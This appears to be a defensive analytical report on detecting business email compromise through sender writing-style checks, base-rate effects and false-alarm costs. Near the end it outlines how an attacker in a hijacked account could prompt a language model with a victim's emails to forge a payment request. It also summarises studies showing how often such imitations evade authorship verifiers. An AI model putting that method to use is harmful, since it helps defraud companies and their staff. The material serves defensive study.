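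The method is much weaker against an attacker who has seen the sender's mail. Collecting more training mail makes this worse, because the profile becomes more varied and a forgery fits it more easily. Delivery traits had the most influence on the support vector machine's decisions. Gascon and colleagues consider them the hardest to forge because an attacker would need access to the sender's own mail infrastructure, which an attacker in Dana's account has.

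The design suited the spoofed addresses of its time, when fewer than 5% of the emails in the collection carried a DKIM signature. Sender authentication, where it is in place, now detects much of the same spoofing. The structure of a message is much less useful for detecting emails sent from a compromised account.

### Trend Micro: a warning for mail from "the boss"

The security company Trend Micro brought a style check to market in 2018, announcing it in April as a defence against emails that impersonate executives (Trend Micro, 2018). Trend Micro's *Using Writing Style Checks to Stop CEO Impersonations* explains that an administrator first chooses the executives to protect. The software then reads 300 to 500 emails that each has sent, measures up to 7,000 elements of style, such as sentence length and repeated words, and stores the measurements as a profile without the text. The company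 can update each profile regularly as the executive's writing changes.

The check runs only when an email arrives from outside the company under a name similar to a protected executive's, and only after other fraud checks. If the style doesn't match, the recipient sees a warning to contact the executive through a phone number or address in the company directory before acting. The system can also alert the executive. The warning is more useful to Tom than a suspicion score alone because it includes a next step.

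In Trend Micro's own trial, which began in January 2018, the check found 15 attacks impersonating its chief executive, Eva Chen, that earlier checks had missed. The company reported no false alarms. More than 60 customers also tried the system, and it found another 15 attacks at seven of them.

These results show that a style check can add something to other defences, but Trend Micro doesn't report how many forgeries the check missed or how many genuine messages it examined, so readers can't work out its miss rate or its false-alarm rate. The check may have examined few genuine messages, since executives rarely write to their staff from outside accounts. Some did use personal accounts, and administrators could exempt those from the check.

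The check applies only to outside mail, so it would catch an outside sender posing as Dana but would not examine a message from her real account. Trend Micro later extended the analysis to ten languages, including Japanese and Finnish.

### Dube's experiment on two Enron senders

Unlike Trend Micro's product, the check in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (Dube, 2025) is meant for compromised accounts. Dube notes that many organisations don't pass internal email through their security systems, to save money or because they see little benefit. He proposes giving each employee a small neural network that checks the wording of outgoing mail and serves as one signal among several.

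He chose two Enron employees, Kaminski and St Clair, and prepared 369 emails from each by hand. He removed headers and quoted messages but kept subject lines and sign-offs, so many of Kaminski's emails end with "Vince".

The network reads up to 1,024 characters and represents each as 16 numbers. It then slides 192 filters along the text, a third of them seven characters wide, a third five and a third three. Each filter responds strongly to a character pattern that it has learned in training. The network keeps only the strongest response of each filter, which gives a list $h$ of 192 numbers, and computes the probability that the email is genuine:

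$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A result below 0.5 raises an alarm. The network has 17,665 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a language model has. Training on 1,108 emails took about 11 minutes on an ordinary Apple computer, and checking 278 emails took less than two seconds, so computing time is no obstacle to giving every employee their own network.

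Dube built four datasets. For one set of forgeries, he had GPT-4 rewrite each of Kaminski's emails in the tone of the *New York Times*. Another set contained 369 ordinary emails by 11 other Enron employees. A mixed set combined both and added 279 fraudulent emails that language models had written for his earlier paper, *Building a business email compromise research dataset with large language models* (2025). He used 80% of the emails in each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

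Dube calls genuine mail "positive", so his false negatives are false alarms here. The table also includes his baseline, Naive Bayes, which classifies a message by how often its words occur in genuine and forged mail.

| Genuine sender | Forgeries | Network: false alarms | Network: missed forgeries | Naive Bayes: false alarms | Naive Bayes: missed forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski | Rewrites of his own emails | 2 of 62 | 3 of 86 | 4 of 62 | 3 of 86 |
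| Kaminski | Other employees' emails | 2 of 62 | 0 of 86 | 1 of 62 | 12 of 86 |
| Kaminski | Mixed set | 3 of 73 | 0 of 205 | 3 of 73 | 22 of 205 |
| St Clair | Mixed set | 4 of 73 | 0 of 205 | 0 of 73 | 36 of 205 |

The network's false alarm rate was between 3.2% and 5.5%, or one or two false alarms a day for someone who sends 33 emails daily. It missed 3.5% of the rewrites and none of the other forgeries. Naive Bayes raised no false alarms on St Clair's mail, but it missed more than a sixth of the forgeries.

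Each test used so few genuine emails that the false alarm rates are rough estimates. Two errors in 62, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%. The three Kaminski tests also draw on the same 369 genuine emails, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Two errors that Dube reproduces involve messages with almost no prose, so no style check could do much with them. The network flagged a genuine email that consisted of a subject line and a web link, and it accepted a GPT-4 rewrite whose body was just "Much appreciated, Vince".

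#### Why the forgeries were easy

The rewrites are nearly the opposite of what an attacker would send. In one example, Kaminski describes a job candidate as "a very bright and qualified individual". GPT-4's version opens with "Dear Colleague" and praises the candidate's "remarkable blend of intellect and qualifications". The words that best separated genuine from forged mail in the Naive Bayes model included "Thanks", "FYI", "Dear" and "Sincerely". An attacker who had read a few of Kaminski's emails would know to avoid "Dear" and "Sincerely".

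Dube tried something closer to a real attack, giving the model a few genuine emails and asking for hundreds of variants. He chose the newspaper rewrites instead because they were a surer way to get enough emails in a style different from Kaminski's. That is reasonable for training a network to tell two styles apart, but it means the experiment doesn't measure how well the network detects imitation.

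One advantage of the rewrites as test material is that they keep the content of Kaminski's emails, so the network can't separate the two groups by topic alone. It may be able to do so in the other datasets, since Kaminski and his colleagues had different jobs.

Names may have made the St Clair test easier still. Its forgeries are rewrites of Kaminski's mail, emails by other employees, and the ready-made fraud messages. None is written in St Clair's name, as a real attacker's email would be. Because the network keeps each filter's strongest response wherever it occurs, a short sign-off could affect the result as much as a habit that runs through the whole email. The perfect detection rate might therefore partly reflect who signed the messages.

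Dube also trained the network on the same kinds of forgery used to test it. The training data included hundreds of GPT-4's newspaper rewrites, so the network could have learned to recognise those rewrites without learning much about Kaminski's writing. Stringhini and Thonnard had avoided this problem by training IdentityMailer only on legitimate mail and testing it on attacks absent from the training data. Dube could have done something similar by training on other employees' emails and testing on machine-written forgeries. The results therefore support only the conclusion that a network that needs little computing power can separate one person's email from several kinds of other text that it was trained on. Dube leaves adaptive evasion, including forgeries from carefully prompted language models, to future work.

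A thesis from the same month does include imitation. Almutairi (2025), in *An NLP-Driven Framework for Business Email Compromise Detection and Authorship Verification*, compares each incoming email with a stored embedding of the claimed author's writing and tests this on Enron mail and machine-written mimicry. The combined system first checks the content for signs of fraud, then runs the style comparison on the messages that pass. The style comparison reached an F1 score of 93% on a mixture of real and synthetic email. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. It can't be converted into a false alarm rate without further figures, and imitations from one generator may be easier to catch than those of an attacker who picks a different model.

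### Style-based detectors without a sender profile

Some phishing detectors use stylometry without modelling any particular sender. In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025) had GPT-4o write 63 phishing emails and measured 60 stylistic features. The best of their four classifiers reached 96% accuracy. The most useful features included the number of imperative verbs (such as "click" and "verify"), clause density and the use of first-person pronouns.

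These features help show whether a message reads like phishing, but not whether Dana wrote it. Such a classifier might flag a genuine email in which she tells Tom to pay an invoice today, because it also contains an imperative and a deadline, and might miss a forgery with a calm request and no link. The study is also small and covers a single language model, as Teesside University acknowledges in its summary.

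The Teesside researchers also sent their emails through three commercial mail services. Yahoo blocked 90% of the phishing emails, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam. It therefore flagged phishing emails at only about 1.5 times the rate of legitimate AI-written ones, so a flag in this test was weak evidence of phishing despite the high detection rate.

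Security companies are still developing detectors of this kind. Dedenok (2026) reports in *Combating AI-powered BEC attacks* that Kaspersky has trained its product to recognise business email compromise messages written by language models. Such a detector works without anyone's mail history, so it can protect a new employee from the first day but can't compare a message with Dana's earlier mail.

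## False alarms and the value of style as one signal among several

The lowest false alarm rate Dube's network achieved was 3.2%. That might be a nuisance for one person's outgoing mail, but it could make the style check useless for a whole company, because forgeries are so rare that false alarms would outnumber them.

### How many alarms are real

Take $N$ messages with a base rate $b$, a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$. The check flags $bdN$ forgeries and $(1-b)fN$ genuine messages. Dividing the first number by the total gives the share of alarms that are real, and $N$ cancels out:

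$$P(\text{forgery}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

This is Bayes' rule. When forgeries are rare, $1-b$ is almost 1, so the result depends on how $f$ compares with $bd$. About half the alarms are real if the two are equal, and about one in a thousand is real if $f$ is a thousand times larger.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by two break-ins. If the software catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, 66% of its alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge what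 a positive result means.

Dana's firm is too small to show the problem well, so suppose the staff of a larger company send each other 50,000 emails a day. One of them is forged, and the style check catches 95% of forgeries.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 1,600 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.9% |
| 0.002% | 1 | 49% |

A better detection rate would barely change this table because there is only one forgery to catch. Half of the check's alarms would be real only if its false alarm rate were about 1,700 times lower than Dube's best.

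One forgery in 50,000 is also a generous assumption. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019), which describes a detector sold by the security company Barracuda, puts attacks by outsiders posing as employees at fewer than one in 50,000 emails. Attacks from compromised accounts seem to be rarer still. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) reports 110 known incidents of phishing from hijacked employee accounts among 87.4 million employee-sent emails, or about one per 795,000. (An incident is all the mail with one subject line from one account.) The true rate could be higher, because unnoticed attacks go unreported, or lower, because the researchers deliberately included organisations that had reported such attacks. At that rate, the company with 50,000 emails a day would have an incident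 every 16 days, and the style check would raise about 25,000 false alarms in between.

### What a false alarm costs

The best measurements of analysts' time come from *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which reports how long security staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory took to investigate 15,521 alerts about links in emails. The analysts dismissed more than 98% of the alerts in about two seconds each, after checking the subject line (such as "Never Lose Your Keys, Wallet, or Purse Again!"), the sender and the link. The rest took about 30 seconds each.

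At that pace one analyst could get through 1,600 alerts in little more than an hour. But an analyst can't dismiss a style alert at a glance, because the email looks like ordinary office mail from a real colleague and the alert only means that its wording is unusual for her. If someone has to spend five minutes contacting each sender, 1,600 alerts a day will take 133 hours, full-time work for about 17 people.

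In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, Adjei and Ayivor (2025) price a false alarm at about $25 and a missed fraud at $129,192, the average loss per complaint in the FBI's 2024 figures. At those prices, a check pays for itself if it raises fewer than about 5,200 false alarms for each forgery it catches. With one forgery a day, the style check in the example raises about 1,700 false alarms per forgery caught, so it would be worth having. With one forgery per 795,000 emails, it raises about 27,000, which cost about $670,000, or five times the loss prevented.

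So whether a style check is worthwhile can depend on the base rate of fraud, which most companies don't know. The prices also make the check look better than it should, because many forgeries that reach a recipient lead to no payment, so missing one costs less on average than a reported fraud. Adjei and Ayivor also acknowledge that they leave out analysts' limited time and declining attention. Their lowest-cost policy lets almost no email through automatically, which makes sense for their test collection, where half the emails were fraudulent, but not for an ordinary inbox.

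The larger problem may be that people stop paying attention to the warnings. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. More than 99.9% of the style check's alarms would be false. If Tom gets 60 internal emails a day, he will see about two warnings daily, and by the time Dana's account is hijacked he will have clicked past hundreds of them. By comparison, Ho and colleagues calculated that an employee would see a median of two warning pages in nearly four years with the Berkeley detector.

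An average false alarm rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Someone who writes half her mail on a phone, works in two languages or dictates because of an injury will have a more variable style than her colleagues. A check that flags 1% of their messages might flag 10% of hers. She would have to keep proving who she is, and people who see warnings on her mail may start to distrust it. The company could set a looser threshold for her, but the check would then miss more forgeries in her name, which would make her account more attractive to attackers.

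No study of email style checks seems to have measured this directly, but related systems show a similar pattern. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an AI agent looking for hijacked business accounts raised 138 false alarms, 109 of which came from legitimate changes, such as a business switching its language or target market. Adding a stage that drew on accumulated knowledge cut the total to 41, but 32 of those had the same cause. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla, while Grok-3 went from 24.1% to 44.1%. Those models judged whether an email was phishing, not who had written it, and newer ones may do better. But a company that tested only in English would have badly underestimated the false alarms for its Bangla-speaking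 staff.

A user's past email can help reduce false alarms. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes giving it to a language model, so that the model can recognise messages that look odd in general but are normal for that person. A profile of a sender's style works similarly, as long as the sender's habits don't change.

### Blocking, warning or phoning

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the flag. Blocking requires the lowest false alarm rate. BEC-Guard moves suspicious mail out of the inbox without asking an analyst, so Cidon and colleagues aimed for a rate below one in a million. They reasoned that a company with 10,000 employees who each receive 100 emails a day would then lose about one genuine email a day. A style check with a 3.2% false alarm rate would withhold about 32,000 genuine emails a day at the same company, and some would be useless by the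 time anyone released them.

A company can soften the effect of false alarms by using two thresholds, as Adjei and Ayivor suggest. It allows mail with low scores, blocks mail with very high scores and sends the rest to a person. They also suggest sending a person any message of fewer than 15 words that mentions payment, whatever its score. The one forgery that their feature-based model missed, at its chosen threshold, had the subject "Pmnt for Johns-Deleon" and the body "Sent from my phone." That message contains almost no language to analyse, so a rule that doesn't depend on the score makes sense.

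IdentityMailer reduces the work per alarm by asking the sender for a code. Both of Ho's studies reject its false alarm rate as impractical. At Berkeley, which handles more than 250,000 emails a day, a 1% rate would mean at least 2,500 alerts a day. That objection is decisive if analysts must handle the alerts, but weaker if each sender spends a few seconds clearing her own. Still, a sender who has to enter a code several times a day may demand that the company turn the system off.

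Warning the recipient doesn't delay the message, but a warning's usefulness depends on the information it gives. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to judge ten emails, half of them phishing. Ten of the volunteers also saw an explanation of which organisation the sender claimed to represent and what the email asked the reader to do. These volunteers were significantly more accurate than the others and about 13.5 seconds faster per email. But all 20 had a computing background, and because half the emails were phishing, they had no chance to grow tired of false warnings.

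Those explanations also gave readers something to check, such as a conference invitation from an address that doesn't belong to the conference. A style warning rarely does. If Tom is warned that Dana's commas are unusual today, he can't verify that from his desk.

Tom can verify the request by phone. A call works however good the forgery is, because it checks whether Dana made the request, not whether the email sounds like her. The check has to go through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If Tom replies to the email to ask whether Dana really sent it, the attacker can say yes. In one attack that Ho and colleagues describe, the hijacker answered recipients who wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, then deleted the evidence from the mailbox.

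Tom should get Dana's number from the company directory, as Trend Micro's warning advises. An attacker who could imitate Dana's voice would gain little, because the call would go to Dana's phone. Forgers have good reason to discourage such calls, and the email to Tom discourages one with the line "I'm in meetings till 4 so email is best".

A phone call takes two people a few minutes, so nobody would make 1,600 a day based only on a style check. A company can instead require a call whenever a payment goes to new bank details, a rule that needs no style check. Style could still help with requests that no rule covers, or give Tom a reason to call when he would otherwise have made an exception for a director in a hurry.

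### Adding style to other evidence

A flag that is nearly worthless alone can matter when there is already some reason for suspicion. The calculation is easiest in odds. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two pieces of evidence, and each likelihood ratio has forgery on top, then

$$\frac{P(\text{forgery}\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(\text{forgery})}{P(\text{genuine})}\times LR_1\times LR_2$$

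The style check has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.032, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.032\approx30$. Suppose a quarter of forgeries announce changed bank details, compared with one in 2,000 genuine emails. Such an announcement then has a likelihood ratio of $0.25/0.0005=500$. A company would have to estimate these two shares for itself.

Now suppose the attacker imitates Dana well enough to cut the detection rate to 0.22. The false alarm rate stays the same because her genuine mail hasn't changed, so the weight of a flag falls to $0.22/0.032\approx7$.

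| Evidence | Odds of forgery | Probability of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:49,999 | 0.002% |
| Style flag only, no imitation | about 1:1,700 | 0.06% |
| Changed bank details only | about 1:100 | 1% |
| Both, no imitation | about 3:10 | 23% |
| Both, with imitation | about 1:15 | 6% |

The changed bank details provide most of the evidence, but the style flag raises a 1% probability of forgery to a level few people would ignore. Even when the attacker imitates the person's writing style, the flag makes forgery about six times as likely as it would be given the bank details alone.

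Of the company's 50,000 daily emails, about 25 are genuine messages about changed bank details. If staff investigated only the bank-detail emails that the style check flagged, they would have less than one genuine email a day to deal with. They would catch 95% of the forged ones if attackers did not imitate the sender's style, but only 22% if they did. Phoning about all 25 would take perhaps 75 minutes a day across the whole company and would not depend on the attacker's skill. For bank details at least, the company should phone about every email and use style only to decide which calls come first.

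Passing the style check is also evidence, but imitation makes it misleading. At the original detection rate, the likelihood ratio of forged to genuine for an email that passes is $(1-0.95)/(1-0.032)\approx0.05$. If the email announces new bank details, someone who trusts that rate will put the chance of forgery at about one in 1,900. If attackers are imitating senders, the ratio is $0.78/0.968\approx0.8$ and the chance is about one in 125, which is 15 times the risk Tom thinks he is taking. Missed forgeries make the check less useful, and if a pass persuades Tom not to pick up the phone, the check has made him less safe.

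#### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the two weights assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each group of emails. Genuine emails about bank details must be no more likely to trigger a style flag than other genuine emails, and the same must be true of forgeries. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

Dana seldom writes about bank details. When she does, she may paste in a supplier's wording or write more formally than usual, and the check may flag her email. If it flags 20% of her genuine emails on the subject instead of 3.2%, the weight of a flag there falls from 30 to less than 5. The probability of forgery given both signals then falls from 23% to about 5%, even if no attacker has imitated her style.

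Two alarms may also share a cause. If Dana logs in from a new city on a business trip and types short replies on her phone, her trip would set off both a login alarm and a style alarm. Multiplying their weights would count the trip twice. Signals can be related in forgeries too, since an attacker who wants a large payment has the most reason to study Dana's sent folder before imitating her.

A safer method is to measure the second signal only on messages that have already triggered the first. The company would collect genuine emails about changed bank details and count how many the style check flags. This takes more data, because such emails are rare, but it gives the weight for the calculation without assuming that the two signals are independent.

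### Systems that rely on other signals

BEC-Guard's first stage checks only the header, for instance whether an employee's name appears with an address that the employee has rarely or never used. A second stage examines the text and links of the emails that the first stage flagged. Cidon and colleagues trained the system on half of a collection of 200 million emails from several hundred organisations, dating from June 2018, and tested it on the other half. The header stage caught all the labelled attacks but wrongly flagged one genuine email in 6,300, so only 11.7% of its alarms were real. Adding the second stage cut false alarms about 800-fold, to one in 5.3 million. The full system still caught 96.9% of the attacks, and 98.2% of its alarms were real.

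The second stage analyzes the text without comparing it with the claimed sender's style. It removes greetings, names and signatures, then looks for phrases typical of earlier frauds, such as "urgent response". It missed a request for gift cards because its training data contained no such requests. In 2019, Cidon and colleagues considered using style but decided not to rely on it too heavily, because many attackers already took great care to make their emails look legitimate. Language models have since made that easier.

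The detection rate may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers could count only the attacks their own searches had found. At five organisations that had reported missed attacks, the system caught 60 attacks and missed five that month.

PiMRef checks whether the sender's address belongs to the organisation that the email claims to come from. A model picks out the claimed identity and any request for action. The software then looks up the identity in a database of 3,650 organisations and their 4,536 official email domains, and raises an alarm if the email contains a request and the sender's domain isn't listed for that organisation. If the sender claims to be a colleague, it compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. The wording of the rest of the email hardly matters, so Liu and colleagues could use PiMRef to catch 86.4% of 14,672 phishing emails that a language model had tailored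 to individual researchers, compared with 91.2% and 93.1% of the emails in two collections of ordinary phishing.

The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate of 0.81%, but its results list 25 false alarms in 2,103 genuine emails, or 1.19%. On a larger collection of 90,155 genuine emails, the rate was 0.28%, and ten senders caused 216 of the 250 false alarms. Most of these senders were legitimate organisations that send newsletters through another company's domain, so a short list of exceptions would prevent most of the false alarms.

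The base rate affects even the results of PiMRef's field trial. Three volunteers ran PiMRef on 9,369 emails, and 90.3% of its alarms were real. But the researchers had planted 87 of the phishing emails, and the volunteers reported only six others. The 90.3% corresponds to 93 real alarms and ten false ones. Without the planted emails, six of 16 alarms, or 38%, would have been real.

Neither system would protect Tom from a compromised account. BEC-Guard looks for outsiders, and PiMRef would find that Dana's address matches her firm. Ho's two studies cover compromised accounts, but only when the attacker sends a link.

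The 2017 detector used records of site visits and logins, not the text of emails. For each link that an employee clicked, it measured how often colleagues had visited the site before and how recently the first visit was. If the sender's account might have been hijacked, it also checked whether the sender had logged in from a new internet address, how often she had logged in from that city before, and how many other employees had done so. It then ranked each click by the number of other clicks that were no more suspicious on any measure. Dana's trip to a new city would not stand out if she sent a link to a familiar site. This ranking avoids multiplying the measures by weights, and it let Ho and colleagues set a budget of ten alerts a day.

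In about 370 million emails, the detector caught 17 of 19 known attack campaigns, with a false alarm rate of 0.004%. The best of three standard methods for finding unusual events would have had to raise 91 alerts a day to catch the same 17. However, the researchers had found some of those campaigns with earlier versions of the detector, so other campaigns may have escaped both those versions and the final one. The detector caught both campaigns that came from hijacked accounts, but two is far too few to establish a detection rate.

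The 2019 detector needs only past email. Its features are how many people receive a message, whether that group has received mail together before, how obscure the linked website is, and whether the text includes any of about 150 phrases common in phishing. The website and the number of recipients accounted for most of the model's total feature weight, and the phrases for only 6%. Ho and colleagues report that it caught 96 of 110 incidents and raised 316 false alarms on 87.4 million emails. That is fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but only 23% of all alarms were real.

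| System | Main signals | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2017 | Logins, links, sender's history | 89% of campaigns | 0.004% | Yes, if the recipient clicks a link |
| Ho and colleagues, 2019 | Recipients, links | 87.3% of incidents | 0.00036% | Yes, if the email has a link |
| BEC-Guard | Names and addresses, then text and links | 96.9% | 0.000019% | No |
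| PiMRef | Claimed identity and sender's domain | 86–93% | 0.28–1.19% | No |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because each system had different attacks to find. But three of the four have lower false alarm rates than the 3.2% of Dube's network, from 800 times lower for the 2017 detector to about 170,000 times lower for BEC-Guard. Unlike a web address or a login location, which is either familiar or not, a person's wording varies from one message to the next.

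None of the four covers Dana's email to Tom, which comes from the right account, goes to one person and has an attachment instead of a link. Such attacks were uncommon in the 2019 data, where 12 of the 154 hijacked accounts had sent a fake wire transfer request or a malicious attachment, but Ho and colleagues caution that their data would miss narrowly targeted attacks. A defender still has other evidence about the account. Ho and colleagues suggest watching for unusual mailbox searches, and Cidon and colleagues mention suspicious logins and new rules that delete outgoing mail. But an attacker working from Dana's own computer could avoid the login alarm, and a careful one might leave the rules alone. The request and its wording may then be the only evidence.

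### The vendors' dispute over imitation

Security companies disagree about how useful behaviour and style still are as evidence. In October 2026, Proofpoint argued against relying on them. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), the company says attackers can now match a person's writing style, signature and conversation history, so a malicious message no longer looks unusual. It argues that defenders should therefore ask what the sender is trying to get the recipient to do.

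Its main example is an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each email came from a different account, concerned a different property and used different words, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one thread, the attacker sent an enquiry at 2:58 a.m. and the invitation followed 13 minutes later. The meeting link redirected through a genuine Google address to another site.

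This is good evidence against filters that look for repeated text. It is less relevant to sender profiles, because the senders were strangers and the agents had no earlier mail to compare with. The article also cites the FBI's count of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, but very few concerned business email compromise.

Proofpoint has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells software that analyses intent. But its software still analyses behaviour too. A product brief (Proofpoint, 2026) advertises one component that assesses a message's language and intent and another that detects deviations from users' normal behaviour.

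Intent is valuable evidence, and in the worked example the changed bank details were far stronger evidence than the style flag. But intent alone can't show whether a message is genuine, because Dana sometimes does need Tom to pay an invoice today. A detector that judges only the request will treat her and her impersonator alike.

OpenEFA, which sells a style check, takes the opposite view. In *Writing Style Deviation* (March 2026), the company says machine imitations are "often too smooth", with sentences more even in length, fewer mistakes, and none of a real person's inconsistency. It adds that the defender has the sender's whole correspondence with the organisation, while the attacker usually has a limited sample. It gives no detection or false alarm rates to support these claims.

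The point about samples fails when an attacker is inside Dana's account, the situation where OpenEFA most recommends its product, because the attacker can read her mail to Tom as easily as the defender can. OpenEFA's sample forgery doesn't imitate the supposed sender's style. It opens with "Dear Controller" and asks for a transfer "at your earliest convenience", so it is as easy to detect as Dube's newspaper rewrites. The most useful clue is the claim that the sender is in meetings all day and can't take calls, which has nothing to do with style.

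Smoothness could still be a weakness of machine imitations, but it would help detect them only while genuine mail stays rougher, and honest senders who draft with a language model will make their mail smoother too. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection, partly agrees with OpenEFA. Its *Threat Actors Move Beyond Technical Exploits to Target Human Behavior & Trusted Relationships* calls detection "a behavioral challenge".

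All three companies recommend what they sell, and none of these publications reports a test on forgeries written to match a particular sender. The disagreement is about the likelihood ratio of a style flag when the forger has the sender's emails and a good language model. The ratio is close to 1 if Proofpoint is right, but it should stay near the worked example's 30 if OpenEFA is right.

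## Imitating a sender with a prompt and a few samples

The vendors' dispute depends on how often a style check catches a forger who has the sender's emails and a language model. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the simplest version of this attack, giving a model a few samples of someone's writing and telling it what the new message should say. In two of them, authorship verification software rejected most of the forgeries. In the third, it accepted nearly all the forged emails, though probably more because of their content than their style.

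### Human imitators

People imitated each other's writing to deceive long before language models existed. Jamie Starbuck's emails are one example, and Zeng and Nini list others. The killers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 used their victims' phones to text the families. After Christopher Birks murdered his wife Amanda in 2009, he used her phone to text himself and some of her friends. These messages fooled some recipients for a while but did not fool the linguists who analyzed them.

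In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt measured how well people imitate other writers' styles. They had 68 volunteers and paid online workers describe a day in their lives in 500 words, in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. They also collected 33 winning entries from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. A classifier trained on the three novelists then assigned each imitation to one of them. It attributed 47% of the McCarthy imitations, 67% of the Faulkner imitations and 84% of the Hemingway imitations to the novelist being imitated.

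The contest winners had advantages. Most were professional writers, they chose their own topics, and they were competing for trips to Memphis or Florence, while the online workers got $5. The test was also easy to pass, because an imitation only had to resemble McCarthy more than it resembled Hemingway or Faulkner. A style check can reject a text without attributing it to anyone else.

Afroz and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise imitation regardless of the target. It caught 83% of the McCarthy imitations, and 87% of the texts it labelled as imitations were imitations. But the McCarthy imitations were all third-person accounts of a day, while the ordinary texts were mostly essays and reports, so the classifier may have partly learned the topic. On the contest entries, it recognised only 57% of the imitations. The researchers left open which authors are easier to imitate, which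 matters for deciding whose mail a style check can protect.

### The attack in outline

Imitating a sender takes much less effort with a language model. Someone with Dana's password can paste five of her emails into a chatbot and ask for a message in her style telling Tom to pay Corvane today into a new account and not to call. The attacker doesn't have to train a model or know anything about stylometry.

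The results depend heavily on how the researchers supplied the content. Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave the model a summary of a real text, Zeng and Nini gave it another person's text to rewrite, and Gupta and Ishihara gave it only a topic.

### Two opposite results on Enron mail

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested the attack on 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They set aside some texts by each writer and had GPT-4.1 summarise them. They then gave six other models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a summary and five random samples of the writer's other work, and asked them to express the summary in that writer's style.

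The researchers trained neural networks on human-written texts from the same collections to verify authorship, then used them to compare each imitation with the genuine text that had been summarized. For four of the language models, they also produced texts without samples. They ran the machine-text detector GPTZero on those four models' output. Each range in the table runs from the lowest model's result to the highest.

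| Type of text | Verifier accepts, five samples | Verifier accepts, no samples | GPTZero judges human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% | 0–31% |
| Enron emails | 96–97% | 85–86% | 14–54% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% | 0–21% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% | 0–19% |

The verifiers accepted 96% of forged emails when the model had seen five samples of the author's mail, a rate that would make them useless for detecting forgery. But they also accepted about 85% when the model had seen none, so the samples raised the rate by only about 11 percentage points. Emails written without samples could match the author's style only by luck. The verifiers probably accepted them because each imitation had the same content as the text it was compared with, and the verifiers had not been trained to ignore content.

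Another test gives a better idea of what the samples contributed. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to name the author of an email from among 150 Enron employees, and counted how often the right name was among the top five guesses. It was there for 80% of genuine emails, about 60% of imitations based on samples, and about 28% of emails written from a summary alone. So the samples made the classifiers more likely to name the person being imitated, but still less likely than with genuine emails.

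Zeng and Nini also used Enron mail, and their verifiers rejected most of the forgeries. They had GPT-4o rewrite a single text by a non-target author in the style of each target, and did the same with text messages and tweets. Every forgery in a collection had the same content, so content could not help the verifiers match a forgery to its target. Six verifiers then compared each forgery with the target's own writing. N-gram overlap, the impostors method and LambdaG worked on masked text, and the other three, LUAR, STAR and the older AdHominem, were neural networks.

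After calibration, most scores favoured a different author over the imitated sender, for every verifier and type of text tested. STAR's scores were the strongest against the forgeries, while AdHominem's were often close to zero, which leaves authorship open. Scores were most decisive for tweets and least decisive for emails.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an imitation matched a genuine message with the same content. Zeng and Nini tested whether it matched the person's other writing, which is closer to what a style check does, since Tom has no genuine version of the forged request to compare it with. Zeng and Nini's result is therefore the better guide to a check that masks topic, while Wang and colleagues' result is a warning about checks that don't.

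Both studies suggest that email is relatively easy to imitate. Business email follows conventions that models reproduce well, so a generic message may already be close to what many employees write. Blogs and tweets leave more room for personal quirks.

In Zeng and Nini's tests of GPT-4o, elaborate prompts made little difference, and none was consistently better than simply asking the model to rewrite the text as the author of the samples. In one method, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the target. Another gave it the role of an expert mimic and a checklist that included punctuation, rare words, humour and misspellings. In the most elaborate, GPT-4o proposed three plans, voted for the best, wrote five drafts and voted again.

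### Six models on consistent reviewers

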